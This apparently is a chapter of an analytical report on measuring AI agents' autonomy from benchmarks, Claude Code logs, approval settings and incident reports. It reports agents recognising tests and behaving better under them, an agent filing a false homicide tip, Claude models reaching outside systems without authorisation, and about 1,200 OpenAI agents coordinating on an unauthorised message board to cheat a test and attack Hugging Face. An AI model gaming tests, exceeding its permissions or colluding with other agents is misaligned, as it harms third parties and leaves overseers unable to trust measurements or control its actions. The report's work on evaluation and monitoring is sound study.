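In 2026, system cards, the reports that developers publish on the testing of new models, included signs that models know when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the robot experiments, only the operators could know they were in a test. Olsen and Wood's students kept more robots busy once there were prizes, but the robots behaved the same in every session. An AI agent's own behavior may also change when it is being tested.

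This matters most for tests of what an agent does when nobody is watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the scope it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may respect limits better, which would be a large improvement, or it may be better at recognizing that kind of test. We can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

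Suppose an agent recognizes 80 percent of tests and always stays within its limits in those, but exceeds them in 10 percent of all other runs, including those in ordinary use. Testing would show a violation rate of 2 percent, while the rate in ordinary use would be 10 percent. Someone who relied on the tests and left the agent alone for 50 runs would expect one violation but get about five.

An agent that recognizes that it is being tested may ask more questions than usual, which would make its measured unattended time too short. Or it may focus on passing the automatic check, which would raise its score without improving its work. A tester who doesn't know which is happening can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

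More realistic tests should help, such as letting a saved copy of a real session continue without the person. But the copy can't send real emails or make real payments, so an agent may notice when an action doesn't have the effect it should.

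## Logs and incident reports from deployed agents

Logs from deployed agents include the human supervisor's messages, approvals and interruptions. Benchmarks leave out this person, whose attention the robot researchers wanted to save. The logs also cover far more work than any laboratory study. They record how long agents ran, but seldom whether the work was still acceptable or what the supervisor was doing in the meantime.

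### How long Claude Code runs

Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on two sources. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. They also examined about a million tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, but they couldn't link those calls into sessions. They couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify it.

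The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, to over 45 minutes. A typical session has around four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions. At that rate, a turn in the longest 0.1% would occur about once in 250 sessions.

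From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work, and that a doubling of the user base between January and mid-February had changed the mix of users. New users can lower the figure even if nobody changes how they work. If one in 500 turns by existing users lasts more than 45 minutes, and new users add an equal number of turns, none that long, the share drops to one in 1,000. The newsletter Latent Space notes that the figure rebounded when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6.

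Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses somewhat newer data, found a median turn length of 1 minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes among companies using Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile is about twice Anthropic's, but the methods differ. Jellyfish Research includes idle gaps, and its formula can't give a turn less than one minute, so its median is the lowest value possible. In its data, the longest turns jumped above 150 minutes when Opus 4.7 came out and settled near 90 by late April, whereas the earlier rise in Anthropic's data was smooth across model releases.

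### More automatic approval and more interruptions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions, even though they seemed to be supervising less.

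Experienced users can both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often, because approving and interrupting are alternative ways to supervise. A new user who reviews each request has less reason to interrupt, since they can refuse an action before it happens. Suppose each turn includes five actions that need permission. Over 100 turns, a new user might approve 500 actions and interrupt 5 times, while an experienced user with automatic approval might approve none manually and interrupt 9 times. Interruptions nearly double, but the total of manual approvals and interruptions falls from 505 to 9.

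Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. But the same average could also arise if they left sessions with automatic approval unmonitored. If they never interrupted those sessions, which made up 40 percent of the total, and interrupted 15 percent of turns in the other 60 percent, the overall rate would still be 9 percent. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show whether this happened. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

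Neither the approval setting nor the interruption rate measures autonomy by itself. The approval setting shows that a user has given up one kind of check-in, but not how well the agent then works. Users may also interrupt for reasons unrelated to a mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 percent, the user wanted to take the next step personally. A rising interruption rate could mean that users are watching more closely, the tasks are harder or the agent is worse.

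Approvals are also weak evidence that users are paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests to take an action but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. The company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work, and a clearly dangerous command appeared in one permission request partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

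The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, a log of one of the longer sessions would record more than 50 check-ins, most of which involved little supervision.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 percent.

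Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. A drop in approvals after that date would mostly reflect the new setting, so it wouldn't show that the models had become more reliable.

### When the agent stops to ask

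Many turns end because Claude asks a question. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent), clarify a vague request (13 percent), ask for missing credentials or access (12 percent), and get approval (11 percent).

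A missing password would stop any agent, however capable. Stopping to ask a good question can make an agent more useful while making it look less autonomous. Suppose a user asks for a change to "the customer database" and there are two. After 3 minutes, one agent asks which one the user means, gets an answer in 20 seconds, and finishes correctly 20 minutes later. Another agent guesses and works on the wrong database for 45 minutes. The second agent has a much longer turn, but the user has to throw its work away.

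Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, which could shorten its turns if the training works. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it stops.

### Turn duration as a neglect time

A turn can end well before the agent's work becomes unacceptable, or long after, as these four invented turns show:

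| What happened | Turn duration | Time until the work became unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes the job correctly | 1 minute | More than 1 minute |
| The agent asks a sensible question | 3 minutes | More than 3 minutes |
| The user interrupts to change the requirements | 10 minutes | More than 10 minutes |
| The agent reports success but went wrong along the way | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |

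The average turn lasts about 15 minutes, but the only failure came after 5 minutes. The records of the other three turns end before any failure, which is called censoring. Standard methods can estimate a survival curve from such data, but the analyst has to know which turns failed and when. These methods also assume that when a turn ends is unrelated to how close it was to failing, which is doubtful here because agents ask questions when they are unsure and people interrupt when they expect a problem.

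Model speed affects turn duration too. Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times faster, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the model were working the whole time, but often it is working for only part of the turn. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed an overnight run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26 percent of that time, so making it 2.5 times faster would have shortened the run to about 12.3 hours. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

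Jellyfish Research found similar waits among the longest turns. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another repeated a scheduled check every 10 minutes without producing any output. Both would count as highly autonomous if turn duration were the measure.

The amount of work an agent does per prompt also depends on the user's skill. In the June analysis, Anthropic had Claude rate how expert each user seemed at the task. A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Part of the gap comes from what experts work on. After the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step on the five-point scale added 9 percent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes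 to about 40 percent more actions, compared with 140 percent before the controls.

Verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, was also more common in sessions rated intermediate or higher in expertise (28 to 33 percent) than in novice sessions (15 percent). The ratings may be slightly circular, because one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. But the results suggest that a person who knows the subject can give instructions that keep an agent usefully busy for longer, as a robot operator could by queuing enough waypoints for a long trip.

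Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about its own logs, describing autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product."

Turn duration is even less informative when agents direct other agents, because a turn can end with one agent handing work to another without a person checking anything. In Blahunka's 14.6-hour overnight run, a Claude Code session acting as manager approved the plans, started a new agent for each feature and merged the results. Any one agent's turns would have been much shorter than the whole run. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports that, at one firm over a week in November, turns that began with another agent's message accounted for 57 percent of spending on Claude, and turns that a person began accounted for about 20 percent.

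Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. A supervisor of such an agent would need to know how long it has been since a person last checked on it, regardless of how many turns it has taken since. The two Claude Code studies don't cover most use of this kind, because they include only interactive sessions. According to the June analysis, non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity.

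### The missing human time

Nobody can calculate attention demand from these logs, because they give a rough substitute for neglect time but almost nothing for interaction time.

The June analysis found that Claude writes about 2,400 words per turn on average. Suppose it writes them in a 5-minute turn. A user who then reads everything at 240 words a minute needs 10 minutes, which gives an attention demand of 67 percent and a fan-out of 1.5. A user who skims for a minute has an attention demand of 17 percent and a fan-out of 6. A user who watches the screen throughout has no free time. The log would show a 5-minute turn in all three cases, and the gap before the next prompt doesn't show how the user spent the time either.

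Jellyfish Research comes closest to measuring attention demand. It classifies a turn as low-supervision if the human is active for no more than 30 percent of the time. 9 percent of ordinary turns met this definition, compared with 83 percent of the longest. Turn length alone could explain much of that difference. A minute of typing is half the total time if the agent then runs for a minute, but about 1 percent if it runs for 94. The measure also relies on recorded activity, so a person who silently watched for an hour and a half would be counted as inactive.

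In the February study, 73 percent of the API tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. These figures estimate how often a person was involved, not how long they spent. Anthropic treats them as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

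Anthropic concluded in February that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason was that the longest turns had grown smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. Longer turns show that people were willing to let the agent run, but they don't show whether the additional work was any good.

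A second reason came from Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence because it includes results. However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, whereas the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions. Interventions per session can also fall without any reduction in supervision. If someone splits a session with six interventions into two sessions with three each, the average halves but the total stays the same. And since Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, it may have missed silent failures.

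The study also compared the 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly 5 hours for Opus 4.5. Anthropic points out that the two aren't directly comparable. The time horizon is measured in human working time and turn length in clock time, so the gap depends on how fast the agent works. An agent ten times as fast as a person would finish 5 hours of human work in 30 minutes, less than the 42-minute turn. At three times human speed, it would need 100 minutes.

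Even experienced users interrupted only about 9 percent of turns, so the rest ended when the agent finished or stopped on its own. If people are holding agents back, they do it mainly by choosing not to give them some tasks, and those tasks don't appear in a log of completed turns.

The results for auto mode give the claim some support, since fewer human approvals weren't associated with more harm. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

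However, the comparison depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions each include 10 harmful ones. If the systems flag all of these, plus 150 harmless manual sessions and 410 harmless auto mode sessions, then about 6.3 percent of flagged manual sessions and about 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions are harmful, even though the modes are equally risky. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task. And in auto mode a classifier checked the agent's actions, so the result describes the agent and the classifier together.

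Users probably withhold some autonomy deliberately. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode and checks in when needed. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he returns to approving each comment before it goes out. He is stricter here because a mistake would affect other people, though the agent may be no worse at this work.

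Agents doing routine coding plausibly need fewer approvals than users once gave them, especially since people seem to have paid little attention to many of those approvals. It is harder to tell from logs whether these agents could also run acceptably for longer between check-ins. A better test would give agents the same tasks, randomly assign longer or shorter intervals between check-ins, and have someone check all the finished work for errors.

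### Failures that took weeks or months to find

In the February study, 0.8 percent of API tool calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would take about eight such actions.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports one such action. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The police didn't know until Anthropic notified them 81 days later, on October 7. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

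*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, the call to the police came no more than about 19 days after the discovery, and most of the delay was in detection.

The record existed from the first day, but nobody recognised its significance. To shorten the delay, a person or other software would have had to look at what the agent had submitted. Checking every 20 minutes that the agent was still running would not have helped.

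The case is one of a wider group described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. The company found several kinds of unwanted behaviour on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local government agencies. It judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the security incidents the company had disclosed in July and September.

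One of those more serious incidents went undetected for longer, about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during security tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

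The year's largest published incident involved OpenAI's agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent a total of six days at OpenAI reconstructing how agents in a July security test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents running separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack.

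People can know that something has gone wrong without knowing how much. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack was thought to have involved one or two agents until the investigation appeared on August 26. The public learned the attack's real size about six weeks after it ended. If a supervisor measures detection delay only up to the first sign of trouble, the measurement can leave out most of the time needed to find out what has to be repaired.

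The attack also breaks the assumption that agents are independent, which underlies both the fan-out equations and the practice of measuring neglect time on one agent at a time. OpenAI's agents were meant to be independent, but the separation between them failed. Suppose single-agent tests show that one agent in 1,000 does something seriously wrong during a day. With 1,000 agents that have no contact, a supervisor would expect about one such agent. If the agents can exchange messages, what one of them discovers may spread to hundreds, and the single-agent figure doesn't account for this.

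### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

Companies publish the incidents they notice and consider worth reporting, so the published cases don't show how often incidents occur across all runs. Even when the number of runs is known, the incident rate depends heavily on which runs are included.

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts. Three of the incidents were among the original 141,000 transcripts, which all came from security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That is a rate of one in 47,000. Because the first rate includes many runs in which the agent had no chance to reach an outside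 system, and the second comes from tests without the safeguards that released models have, neither rate measures how often an ordinary user should expect an agent to do something similar.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on its test, so the 1,200 on the message board were between about 1 and 6 percent of them. Because these agents influenced each other, their behavior is closer to one large failure than to 1,200 separate ones. Another test of the same size might produce no such agents, or thousands.

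A search can also miss cases. Anthropic's wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but incidents that people have already found may be easier to detect than the rest. The scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would not have picked out an agent that damaged files on its own machine without going online.

The published detection delays are probably too short for a similar reason. A report from October can't include a July failure that takes a year to find. An average over the known cases therefore leaves out the slowest discoveries, as well as failures that nobody will ever find.
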